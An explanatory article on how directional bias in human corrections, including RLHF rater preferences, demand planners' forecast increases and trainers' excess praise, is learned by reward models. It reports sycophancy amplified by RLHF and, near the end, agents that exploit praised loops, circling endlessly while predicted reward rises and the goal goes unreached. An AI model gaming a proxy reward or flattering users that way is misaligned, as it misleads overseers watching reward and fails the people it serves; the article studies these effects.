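# Directional bias in human corrections and what reward models learn from it

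## How one-sided human errors can reach a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an answer is clear or its tone suits the question. People judge a sample of answers, and a separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict those judgments and score new answers. Developers then train the chatbot's language model to produce answers that score highly, so the reward model's scores replace human judgments for answers that no human reads.

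Human errors do little lasting harm when they fall evenly in both directions, but some fall mostly in one direction. Raters may favor the longer of two answers, or the one that agrees with them, and a planner who corrects sales forecasts may raise them more often than sales justify. A reward model trained on such judgments can learn the bias, and a language model trained against that reward model can end up more biased than the raters were.

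### Noise and directional bias

Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10, and 1,000 raters each miss that score by about two points, as often too high as too low. These errors are noise, and the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. The average of all 1,000 will therefore usually be within about 0.06 points of 6 (2 divided by the square root of 1,000).

If the same raters, with the same scatter, score half a point too high on average, their mean comes out near 6.5, again give or take 0.06. The spread of the ratings doesn't reveal the error. Collecting 100,000 ratings narrows the margin to 0.006 but doesn't remove the extra half point. An error that leans one way on average is called a directional bias, and more judgments make the wrong figure more precise without correcting it.

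The same arithmetic applies when people choose between two answers. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work it through for the untested hypothesis that raters under sustained stress drift toward emotionally validating answers. If a fifth of all judgments come from raters in that state, and the state adds 15 percentage points to their chance of picking the validating answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by 0.2 × 0.15, or three points, from 50 to 53 percent. Among 1,000 votes, that means about 30 extra against a chance scatter of about 16, which is easy to overlook, but among 100,000 votes it means 3,000 extra against a scatter of about 160.

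Shared working conditions also make the number of raters misleading. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if raters work in groups of 200 and judgments within a group correlate at just 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation increases the noise but does not change the three-point shift.

### The forms a correction takes

A correction here means any human signal meant to change a system's output. For example, a planner might change a forecast from 400 units to 450, or an editor might rewrite a chatbot's paragraph. Feedback also counts, such as a rating of four out of five, a thumbs-down, a trainer telling a robot "good", or a choice between two answers.

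The last form dominates for language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes training on relative choices as common practice, with any ratings kept as side information. One reason is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some interfaces ask how much better the preferred answer is, on a scale of up to eight steps, but developers usually keep only which answer was preferred.

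The form of feedback determines what a reward model can learn. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) built reward models for six forms of feedback on simulated robots and driving tasks. Their model learned to reproduce the number itself from ratings, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between its score and the rater's. It learned only which of two attempts should score higher from comparisons. They also treated each correction as a comparison, with the improved attempt preferred to the original. Edited text can be used in the same way. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes training a model either to imitate the user's edited version or to prefer it to the draft.

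### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the usual training recipe, which ChatGPT largely adopted. According to Lambert, training InstructGPT took roughly 10,000 worked examples to teach the question-and-answer format, comparisons on 33,000 prompts (user requests) to train the reward model, and another 31,000 prompts for the final stage.

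In the comparison stage, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a person says which is best. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct, since all the answers may be wrong.

The reward model turns these verdicts into scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a rule that links scores to choices. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

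Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the real choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model put the chosen answer two points ahead, and about 2.13 if it put that answer two points behind.

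Under this rule, the chance of a "wrong" choice depends only on the gap between the scores. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that the usual method gives all raters one fixed level of consistency, whereas cognitive biases shift real judgments away from the scores in systematic ways that vary with context.

In the last stage the language model itself changes. Researchers call the model in training the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

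average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a proxy, and a policy optimized against it without limit will produce answers that score well but help nobody. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from its starting point to increase reward. Optimization pressure is how hard the process pushes toward high reward. Developers can also apply it without further training by drawing N answers from the model, scoring them all and keeping the top one. A larger N applies more pressure.

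According to the November 2026 edition of Lambert's book, RLHF is now one of several stages in final training, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Preference training mostly shapes style and subtler qualities that are hard to quantify. AI judges now supply some of the preference data too, but the leading laboratories do not publish how much. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The most common such method, direct preference optimization, keeps the Bradley-Terry link between choices and rewards, so directional bias in the comparisons can still reach the trained model.

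### Which errors cancel and which survive

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. For example, a long answer A and a short answer B might respond to the same question, with B better by half a point.

| Rater | Score of A (long) | Score of B (short) | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges quality alone | 1.0 | 1.5 | 38% |
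| Scores everything one point too high | 2.0 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Adds 0.8 for length | 1.8 | 1.5 | 57% |

The generous rater in the second row does not affect comparisons, because the same person judges both answers and general generosity raises both equally. Generosity can distort ratings, but only if it is uneven. If every answer gains one point, the order of the answers stays the same and what the policy learns does not change. But if a generous rater grades one batch and a strict rater grades another, a model trained to reproduce the ratings will overestimate the quality of the first batch. A thumbs-up has the same weakness, because the rater judges each answer alone.

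Comparing answers does not cancel the bias of the rater in the third row, who favors a feature. The bonus for length goes to only one answer, so it remains after the subtraction and here reverses the verdict. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that such a preference, for example for familiar formats or concise answers, can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. The learned score is then quality plus the bonus, and it correctly predicts every choice raters will make. A model without the bias would, if anything, predict those choices less well, so a reward model's accuracy on held-out human choices cannot show that it is free of the raters' bias.

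A small bias in human ratings produces a small reward bonus. In the stressed-rater example, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that the shift from 50 to 53 percent corresponds to about 0.12 points of reward. One pair with such an error has little effect, but a bonus that recurs across thousands of prompts pushes the policy in a consistent direction.

The choice of pairs matters too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a formal study of models that endorse users' false beliefs, shows that only mixed pairs, in which one answer has a feature and the other lacks it, can open a gap in reward between the two kinds of answer. The feature in the study is agreement with the user, but the same reasoning applies to length. If every comparison in a dataset matched two answers of equal length, the raters' preference for long answers could not affect their choices.

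Uneven attention can distort the scores even when most raters choose the better answer in every pair. In an example from Xing, answer A is truly best, B second and C worst. Raters easily see that B is better than C and choose B 88 percent of the time. A's advantages are harder to spot, so raters choose A only 60 percent of the time against either B or C. With 100 votes on each pair, A gets about 120 wins and B about 128, and the fitted scores rank B above A. Xing also looked at votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers, and found inconsistencies that no single set of scores can reproduce exactly. They were of the kind that uneven attention would produce, and larger than sampling noise could explain.

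### Why a bias needs a standard

Raters who pick the longer answer in 60 of 100 comparisons may not be biased, because the longer answers may have been better. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe several ways a reward model could come to favor length. Raters may be rewarding informativeness, which tends to come with length, and the reward model may have learned to favor length instead. Raters may like longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. Or they may be tired, or unable to judge the content, and fall back on a rule of thumb that longer is better. The votes could look the same in all three cases.

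Xing proves that any set of true qualities could have produced exactly the observed votes, given some pattern of default preferences. Separating true quality from default preferences therefore requires information from outside the comparisons, and neither more votes nor a bigger reward model can replace it.

Three kinds of outside standard are available. The first is a recorded outcome, such as how many units a shop later sold. The second is an answer that can be checked with a key, a calculation or a test program. The third is a matched pair, meaning two versions of an answer that have the same content and differ, as nearly as possible, only in the suspected feature. All three have limits. An answer key can show whether an answer is correct, but not whether the explanation helped. Matched pairs are never perfect, because a writer who doubles an answer's length with padding will usually change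 its tone as well. Where no standard exists, as with two decent poems, it would be hard to defend calling a steady preference for rhyme an error rather than a taste.

The standard differs from case to case:

- For planners who adjust demand forecasts, it is the sales later recorded.
- For people who train agents with praise and blame, it is the task itself, whose right actions the experimenter knows in advance.
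- Agreement with a user counts as bias where the user's belief is checkably false.
- A taste for length shows up in pairs matched in content.
- A taste for confident wording needs matched pairs too, along with a check on whether the confident answer was right.
- For raters who approve wrong work, and for a model that turned overconfident under a length penalty, the test is again a checkable answer. In the second of these, the comparison is between the confidence the model expresses and how often it is right.

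### Three questions for every case

Are the human judgments biased relative to the standard they are measured against? Does the reward model learn the same bias from them? And is the bias larger in the reward model or the policy than it was in the human judgments?

A bias in the raters does not always carry over to the reward model, or grow in the trained model. Raters can strongly prefer longer answers without the reward model learning that preference, if the data contain no pairs of a long and a short answer. A bias toward length can also originate in the reward model, as in the first interpretation that Shah and colleagues give, where raters want information rather than length. Whether training amplifies a bias depends on the optimization pressure and on which answers receive the highest rewards, since Shapira and colleagues prove that selecting for reward increases whatever is overrepresented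 among those answers. To establish amplification, a researcher has to measure the same bias in both the raters and the trained model, on a comparable scale.

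## Demand planners who adjust computer forecasts

Manufacturers and shops need to predict how much of each product they will sell in the next week or month. Software usually makes a first forecast by projecting past sales forward, and employees called demand planners can then change it. For example, a planner may know that a promotion starts next month, while the software has only the sales history. Sales figures later show whether the change made the forecast more accurate.

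### Four British companies

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. The detailed figures are in a working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006). In the journal version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) concluded that planners had a general bias toward optimism.

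For each product and period, the researchers compared the software's forecast, the planners' final forecast and actual sales. They also interviewed the planners and sat in on the meetings where staff from sales, marketing and production agreed on the final numbers. All the planners they interviewed said accuracy was one of their goals.

On average, the companies changed 75 percent of their forecasts. The three manufacturers changed between 61 and 92 percent, but the retailer's planners, who had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, changed only 8 to 14 percent of those in the study. The retailer supplied most of the data, so planners had changed just 19 percent of all 66,068 forecasts in the working paper. Many changes were very small. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings tend to change more of the early forecasts and accept the later ones as they tire.

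The main measure of accuracy was percentage error, the gap between forecast and sales as a share of sales. At the three manufacturers, the planners' changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. The working paper's figures for those companies show very different results for increases and cuts:

| | Forecasts planners raised (4,013) | Forecasts planners cut (3,392) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, software alone | 29.1% | 46.9% |
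| Average error after the change | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Median error, software alone | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| Median error after the change | 17.6% | 15.7% |
| Median lean, software alone | 9.8% too low | 14.0% too high |
| Median lean after the change | 9.4% too high | 2.2% too low |
| Right direction, too small | 33.6% | 46.5% |
| Right direction, too large | 32.0% | 25.2% |
| Wrong direction | 34.4% | 28.3% |

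The planners were fairly good at choosing which forecasts to change. The forecasts they raised had typically been too low, and those they cut had been too high. But their increases were about twice as large as needed, turning a shortfall of 9.8 percent into an excess of 9.4 percent. The forecasts they cut ended up close to actual sales.

The average errors make the increases look worse than they typically were. A forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100 percent of sales, but one that is too high can miss by any amount, so a few huge overestimates can dominate the average. Measured by median error, increases improved accuracy slightly, though less than cuts did.

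Larger changes tended to help more. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners need nerve to make a big change, so they make one only when they have good information. In the working paper, 74 percent of the larger increases went in the right direction, compared with 55 percent of the smaller ones. But the planners' bias also grew with the size of the change. Fildes and colleagues tested a rule that cancelled the smallest half of all changes. It did little for accuracy, because large increases caused most of the damage.

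### Changes in the wrong direction

Suppose the software predicts sales of 600 units, a planner raises the forecast to 650, and the company sells 580. The software's forecast is off by 20 units, or 3.4 percent of sales, and the planner's is off by 70, or 12.1 percent. Fildes and Goodwin call this a wrong-sided adjustment, and it always makes the forecast worse.

Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, measure a planner's adjustment by dividing the change made by the change needed. A ratio of 1 is a perfect adjustment. Between 0 and 1, the change helps but is too small. Between 1 and 2, it is too large but still brings the forecast closer to sales, and above 2 it makes the forecast worse. A negative ratio means the planner moved the forecast in the wrong direction. For example, adding 50 units when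 the forecast needed to fall by 20 gives a ratio of −2.5.

More than a third of the manufacturers' increases were in the wrong direction, compared with 28 percent of their cuts. These mistaken increases added an average of 44 points to the percentage error, while the mistaken cuts added 11. Some mistakes of this kind are unavoidable when sales are hard to predict. *JudgeCast* (2026), for example, describes a forecasting system that automates forecast adjustments and also makes some in the wrong direction. The evidence of bias is therefore the imbalance between increases and cuts.

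Fildes and colleagues checked whether planners had adjusted forecasts in the wrong direction only because they misjudged the timing of promotions, so that the extra sales arrived a month late. If so, the next adjustment should seldom have been in the wrong direction too. But 43 percent of the increases that followed a wrong-direction adjustment were also in the wrong direction.

Fildes and Goodwin estimate that eliminating half of the wrong-sided increases would have improved accuracy by 7 percentage points, and that allowing only cuts would have raised the benefit of the planners' adjustments from 3.6 points to more than 20.

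The two figures in that comparison seem to cover different sets of forecasts. In the working paper, cuts reduced error by an average of 20.3 points across the forecasts that planners cut. The 3.6-point gain is an average over all 7,405 forecasts that they changed in either direction. Averaged over that larger group, a ban on increases would have reduced error by about 9 points, still more than double the actual gain. Fildes and Goodwin do not recommend a ban for most companies, because planners sometimes know about a coming event that the software cannot take into account.

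### Later studies and AI forecasts

Later research confirmed the difference between increases and cuts, but gave less support to the idea that planners improve forecasts overall. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) applied the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Increases were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while cuts typically helped, especially large ones. But adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. The usual reason for letting planners intervene is that they have information the software lacks, but the researchers found little evidence that planners used it well. Planners seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

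The same pattern appears when planners adjust AI forecasts. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million forecasts that an AI system made for a large European retailer in 2019, each for one product in one store on one day. Planners made large increases more often than large cuts, and the increases were often inaccurate. The large cuts were generally more accurate. On average, the planners' adjustments did not improve the AI's forecasts.

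According to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked, planners changed about 5 percent of the forecasts, and half of those changes helped. Hoberg suggests that planners were too optimistic. They also double-counted, according to the summary, by adjusting for weather or discounts that the AI had already taken into account. A planner who adds sales for a discount already in the forecast will overshoot even without being optimistic.

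Planners also respond to what they think of the system. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) ran two laboratory experiments and analyzed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with AI. Adjustments depended partly on the system's recent errors. Users lowered forecasts that ran too high and raised those that ran too low. They reacted more strongly to errors when they believed the forecasts came from AI, and made smaller changes as the system improved.

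Researchers disagree on when human changes are most useful. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023), a retail field experiment, found that people improved machine-learning forecasts most when the forecasts looked far ahead and uncertainty was low. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, reports that overrides can help when past data are scarce or uncertainty is high.

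### Is it optimism?

Fildes and Goodwin attribute the excessive increases to optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. But an optimistic planner should also cut forecasts too little when the news is bad. At the manufacturers, about 46 percent of the forecasts that planners cut were still too high, roughly what would be expected from unbiased planners. The working paper still treats the cuts as evidence of optimism. If optimism is the cause, it seems to have affected these planners mainly when the news was good.

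A laboratory experiment produced the opposite error. Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal (2015), in *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, asked students to adjust computer forecasts for products about to go on promotion. The students knew that promotions raised sales by 50 percent on average, and saw up to four reasons why the next one might do better or worse. The 112 participants in the analysis raised the forecasts by only 30.8 percent on average. Even when they saw four encouraging reasons, they raised them by 43.9 percent.

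The researchers also tried to create wishful thinking by promising some students a reward if a promotion raised sales by more than 50 percent, but this made no difference. They think the students chose a figure between the computer forecast and sales in the previous promotion, which would explain why their forecasts were too low.

Planners may still be too optimistic at work, where they may feel responsible for a promotion or want to please a manager. The size of the promotion effect may also matter. Fildes and colleagues mention a manufacturer whose planners were too optimistic about promotions, and whose promoted sales averaged only 8.7 percent above the computer forecast. Someone who added 30 percent for every promotion would look far too optimistic at that company and too cautious in the laboratory.

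### The cost of running out

The retailer's planners seemed the most optimistic of all, partly because they deliberately entered more than they expected the shops to sell. Their increases raised the average error from 32 to 65 percent, and 83 percent of those increases were too large or in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage. If the software predicted 500 units, they might enter 550 to be safe.

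Aiming above likely sales makes sense when a shortage costs more than a surplus. If each unit of unmet demand costs a shop four times as much as each unit left over, the cheapest stock level is the one that demand will exceed one time in five. If demand averages 500 units and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60, that level is about 550. This is the right amount to stock, although it would be 10 percent too high as a forecast of average demand.

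The retailer's planners had never decided what risk of running out was acceptable, or checked whether their figures led to too much stock. They also called these figures forecasts, so colleagues could mistake them for likely sales. If another department then adds safety stock (a reserve against forecast errors), the company may pay for the same caution twice. *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* (2026) explains that an optimistic bias inflates the forecast, and also inflates the reserve because the calculation treats the bias as random uncertainty.

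Planners may shift their forecasts in this way even when they have no reason to. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, tested 368 people, most of them experienced forecasters. The researchers asked participants for the most likely level of sales, paid them for accuracy and told them other departments would deal with stock. Some participants also learned the retailer's service level, its target for how reliably to keep the product in stock.

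For a product with a long shelf life, people who saw no target were almost unbiased, forecasting 0.3 percent too low in ordinary weeks and 1.2 percent too low in promotion weeks. Those who saw a target of 98.5 percent forecast 3.4 percent too high in ordinary weeks and 7.2 percent too high in promotion weeks. A target of 85 percent, which the industry regards as low, did not raise forecasts. Because the upward bias appeared only with the high target, there is little support for general optimism about sales as the cause. Instructions and payment for accuracy did not keep concern about shortages out of the forecasts.

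Franses, Legerstee and Paap (2017), in *Estimating loss functions of experts*, used a regression on real forecasts to estimate how unequally experts weigh predicting too much and predicting too little, and how biased their forecasts are. The experts behaved as if predicting too little was worse. The method assumes that sales and forecasts follow bell curves. In principle, guarding against shortages can be told apart from simple optimism, because someone guarding against shortages should add more for products with erratic sales, while an optimist need not.

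### Pressure from colleagues

Planners may also submit a forecast they don't believe. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, reviews studies of companies where departments deliberately pushed forecasts up or down to suit their own interests. A sales team might want a high forecast to avoid running out of stock. But *Judgmental forecasting in the presence of loss functions* points out that some marketing executives earn rewards for beating the forecast, which gives them a reason to keep it low. In one US survey that the 2006 working paper cites, 70 percent of respondents preferred to forecast too low.

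Incentives can therefore explain why the direction of bias differs between companies, but they give no reason to expect planners everywhere to forecast too high. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a study at a large retailer, also found that overrides can do harm when planners face pressure from stakeholders or poorly designed incentives.

There is strong evidence that planners raise forecasts too far, but much weaker evidence that wishful thinking is the main reason. The cause matters to a company trying to fix the problem, because removing wishful thinking should improve its decisions, but removing a deliberate margin could leave its shelves empty unless it sets aside a reserve elsewhere. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of what planners contribute. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts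 shops, where letting staff override the forecasts behind an inventory system raised profits by 4.92 percent on average, compared with full automation. It also reports that better forecasts do not necessarily bring higher profits.

### Correcting the planners with recorded sales

A company can correct a stable bias without knowing its cause, provided it wants a forecast of likely sales. It compares two numbers for each past adjustment. The change made is the planner's forecast minus the software's, and the change needed is actual sales minus the software's forecast. A regression then finds the multiplier k that best fits

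change needed ≈ k × change made

For the next forecast, the company multiplies the planner's change by a number, k, and adds the result to the software's figure. If k is 1, planners' changes are about the right size on average, and if it is 0.5, the company should halve them. Increases and cuts need separate values of k because planners make different errors in each direction.

This method requires recorded sales, because a model trained to predict them can learn how much weight to give each change the planners make. A model trained to reproduce the planners' final forecasts would treat their excessive increases as correct and learn the same bias.

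The 2006 working paper uses a slightly more flexible version, which also adjusts the weight on the software's forecast. For the three manufacturers together, the best predictions were

- after an increase: 0.987 × software forecast + 0.450 × planner's change
- after a cut: 0.995 × software forecast + 0.989 × planner's change

The planners' increases therefore deserved less than half their weight, and their cuts needed almost no correction. If a planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650 units, the formula gives 592 + 22.5, or about 615. If the planner cuts it from 600 to 550, the formula gives 597 − 49.5, or about 548.

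In the earlier example, the company sold 580 units. The corrected forecast of 615 reduces the planner's error from 70 units to 35, but the software's original forecast was off by only 20. The formula shrinks every increase by the same proportion and can't identify the ones that should have been cuts.

A weight below 1 can reflect noise rather than directional bias. If a planner's information is unreliable, shrinking the changes will improve the forecasts even if the planner has no tendency to aim high. But noise alone should reduce the weights for both increases and cuts, unless good news is less reliable than bad. The gap between 0.450 and 0.989 therefore suggests a bias in one direction.

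Fildes and colleagues fitted the corrections to about 80 percent of the data and tested them on the rest. For the manufacturers' increases, the correction reduced the average error from 42.5 to 32.9 percent, but the software alone had an average error of 32.3 percent. The median error was 18.9 percent for the corrected forecasts, 21.0 for the software and 21.7 for the planners, so the increases did contain useful information once the formula had shrunk them.

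The test also shows why direction matters. Halving every change, a simpler remedy, made the manufacturers' increases more accurate. But it raised the average error of their cuts from 29.8 to 49.3 percent, because it undid half of each useful cut. The regression slightly reduced the error of the cuts, from 29.8 to 28.6 percent.

Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, found that a considerable part of the error in adjusted forecasts was predictable, and that simple models based only on the size of the adjustment corrected it well. A debiasing procedure also improved forecasts in the 2025 analysis of six studies. *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (2025) describes a related method that uses the planner's adjustment as one of several inputs to a forecasting model.

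These corrections can stop working if people change their behavior. Fildes and colleagues warn that planners may make less effort once they know a formula will alter their numbers, and that training may change the bias the formula was built to remove. Planners may also try to cancel the correction. Someone who knows the company counts only 45 percent of each increase can enter 111 extra units to get 50.

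Companies can also try to prevent bad adjustments. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which reports a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, recommends limiting adjustments, asking for written reasons and checking the results. In the survey, 69 percent of companies said they recorded reasons, but Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

Showing planners how the software reached its forecast may help too. In an online experiment with Walmart sales data, Feddersen found that people made fewer harmful changes when they could see the forecast's components, such as its trend and weekly cycle. Harmful changes were most common when participants could adjust those components, and participants were most satisfied with the version that showed no components.

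## People who train agents with praise and blame

People can train a program by watching it act and rewarding or punishing what it does, instead of correcting its output. An agent is a program that chooses actions, such as a simulated robot, and the trainer's reward is a number, positive for praise and negative for blame. Researchers were building models to predict these rewards years before anyone used RLHF on chatbots. Trainers usually gave more praise than blame, so the models learned to predict more praise than blame, and some of the agents then avoided the goal their trainers were trying to teach.

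### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The kitchen had a shelf, a table and an oven, and the robot could move between them, pick up objects, put them down and use one on another. To succeed, it had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt.

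Players trained a robot, Sophie, by using the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 whenever they liked. They could not tell it what to do. They trained it for as long as they thought necessary and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task it could then do alone. All but one of the players succeeded.

On average, 69.8 percent of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already favored praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, which counted against the researchers' initial suspicion that the robot had earned the praise by improving. In that quarter, 16 of the 18 players gave more positive than negative rewards, according to a later article on the game cited by Knox and Stone (2014) in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

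Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players treated Sophie as a social being that needed encouragement. Several players said they believed the robot would learn better from positive feedback. The researchers also suggest that, because the robot showed no immediate reaction to punishment, players may have concluded that blame had no effect and stopped using it.

Follow-up experiments give some support to both ideas. According to a summary by MacQuarrie (2012), praise and blame evened out when players could reward the robot itself rather than the general state of the kitchen. Players may have moved their encouragement to the new channel. In another version, where the robot could undo an unwanted action, players felt less ignored and the robot learned faster.

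Players could attach a reward to a particular object, and 15 of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or tray while it was still empty on the shelf. The researchers interpret these rewards as hints about what to pick up next rather than judgments of past behavior. The learning program had no mechanism for using them as hints, so it treated them like any other reward for the current state of the kitchen.

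### The surplus in other tasks

Knox and Stone looked for the same pattern in two of their earlier experiments, in which 27 people had trained agents to play Tetris and 19 had trained a simulated car to climb a hill. They added up each person's positive and negative rewards. Of the 46 trainers, 45 had given more praise than blame, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game had given more praise than blame.

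*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this surplus of praise as a known bias in ratings, called "asymmetry bias". Its strength varies. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024) had 14 people use only the words "yes" and "no" to teach what they thought was a software agent, though a second participant was secretly steering it. "Yes" was more common overall, but the difference was statistically significant for only five of the 14 teachers. The researchers had asked them to speak as they would to a two-year-old, which may have encouraged praise. Teachers also tended to say "no" more loudly, so a word count may exaggerate how positive they were.

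An agent that does most things right deserves mostly praise, so more praise than blame is not necessarily an error. The Tetris players and the early rounds with Sophie are better evidence of bias because the agents were doing badly. Even there, the counts do not show whether people rewarded the correct actions. Knox and Stone's further experiments tested the rewards more directly, by training agents on them.

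### How praise can keep an agent from its goal

Knox and Stone's agents use a method called TAMER, which resembles the reward modeling in RLHF. The trainer presses one key for +1 and another for −1. People take a moment to react, so the program assigns each keypress to slightly earlier actions. From these examples, a model learns to predict the reward the trainer would give for any action in any situation. Because it learns the numbers themselves, a general surplus of praise raises its predictions. The same surplus would cancel out if trainers compared two actions instead.

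The agent must also weigh reward now against reward later. The discount factor, written γ, sets that balance. It is a number between 0 and 1, and it shrinks a reward that lies t steps in the future to γ^t of its size. The total value of a course of action is therefore

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and so on. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. If γ is 1, a reward a thousand steps away counts as much as one now. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 percent of its value.

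Suppose a trainer wants a robot to reach a door in the far corner of a room, and gives +1 for each step toward the door and nothing for a step away. If the robot circles four tiles, two of its steps go toward the door and two go away from it, so each lap earns 2 points. Knox and Stone use the term "positive circuit" for a loop that earns more praise than blame.

The robot can repeat the loop forever, but reaching the door ends the episode (one attempt at the task), after which it earns no more reward. With a discount factor of 1, the loop's total reward grows without limit, so the policy that maximizes reward never reaches the door, even if the reward there is huge.

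A discount factor slightly below 1 makes the loop's value finite, but it can still be too large. A steady reward of 0.5 per step is worth 0.5 / (1 − γ), which is 50 at a discount factor of 0.99. (The formula in the original paper, Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, misprints this sum as 100, although the sentence around it gives 50. The 2014 article corrects the formula.) If the door is ten steps away and each of those steps earns 1 point, the two courses of action compare as follows:

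| Discount factor | Circling forever | Walking to the door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 9.6 |
| 1 | unlimited | 10 |

At 0.99, the trainer would have to press the reward key about 45 extra times at the door to make walking there worth more than circling.

This trainer praised only good steps. The problem arises when the agent tries to maximize the sum of the praise, because the trainer meant each +1 as something closer to "yes, that way". The total reward for a lap would be zero if the trainer punished every backward step as strongly as they rewarded every forward step, but a trainer who is reluctant to punish won't do that.

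### Testing 19 models of human reward

Knox and Stone tested this with the 19 trainers of the simulated car. In this standard task, called mountain car, the car must drive back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. The researchers built a reward model from each person's training session, stopped updating it, and used it to train new agents at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent made 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps, and the researchers scored it on the last 500 attempts.

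At a discount factor of 1, all 19 reward models led to the worst possible performance, with the cars using all 400 steps without reaching the top. At 0.99, 18 of the 19 models gave the same result. The researchers watched agents trained with five of the models at a discount factor of 1, and in each case the car was repeating a circuit. Many of the agents had performed well earlier in training, then deteriorated quickly.

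Predicted reward went up as the driving got worse. For all 19 models, the agent collected more predicted reward per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0, so anyone who monitored only the reward would have thought training was going well.

The reward models had learned enough of the trainers' excess praise to make endless driving worthwhile for the agents. The result does not show amplification in the sense of the models' rewards being more positive than the trainers' feedback. The harm grew because the agents found praised behavior that they could repeat without finishing the task.

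The 19 people in this test had originally trained agents with a discount factor of 0, and they might have rewarded a more farsighted agent differently. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 online workers train a simulated robot in a maze of 30 squares, with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Agents with higher discount factors reached the goal less often. They then searched each learned reward model for a loop with net praise and found at least one in 35 of the 42. Half of the trainers who had given more blame than praise had still created such a loop.

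### Two remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a discount factor of 0, which makes the agent compare only the immediate rewards of its available actions, so a loop has no advantage. Knox and Stone were the first to point out that earlier projects had discounted human reward much more heavily than programmed reward. One apparent exception used a factor of 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only about 13 percent of its value.

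An agent that considers only the next reward needs guidance at every step. It can learn a route, but not that the purpose of the route is to reach the destination. If something blocks the route, the trainer has to teach a new one.

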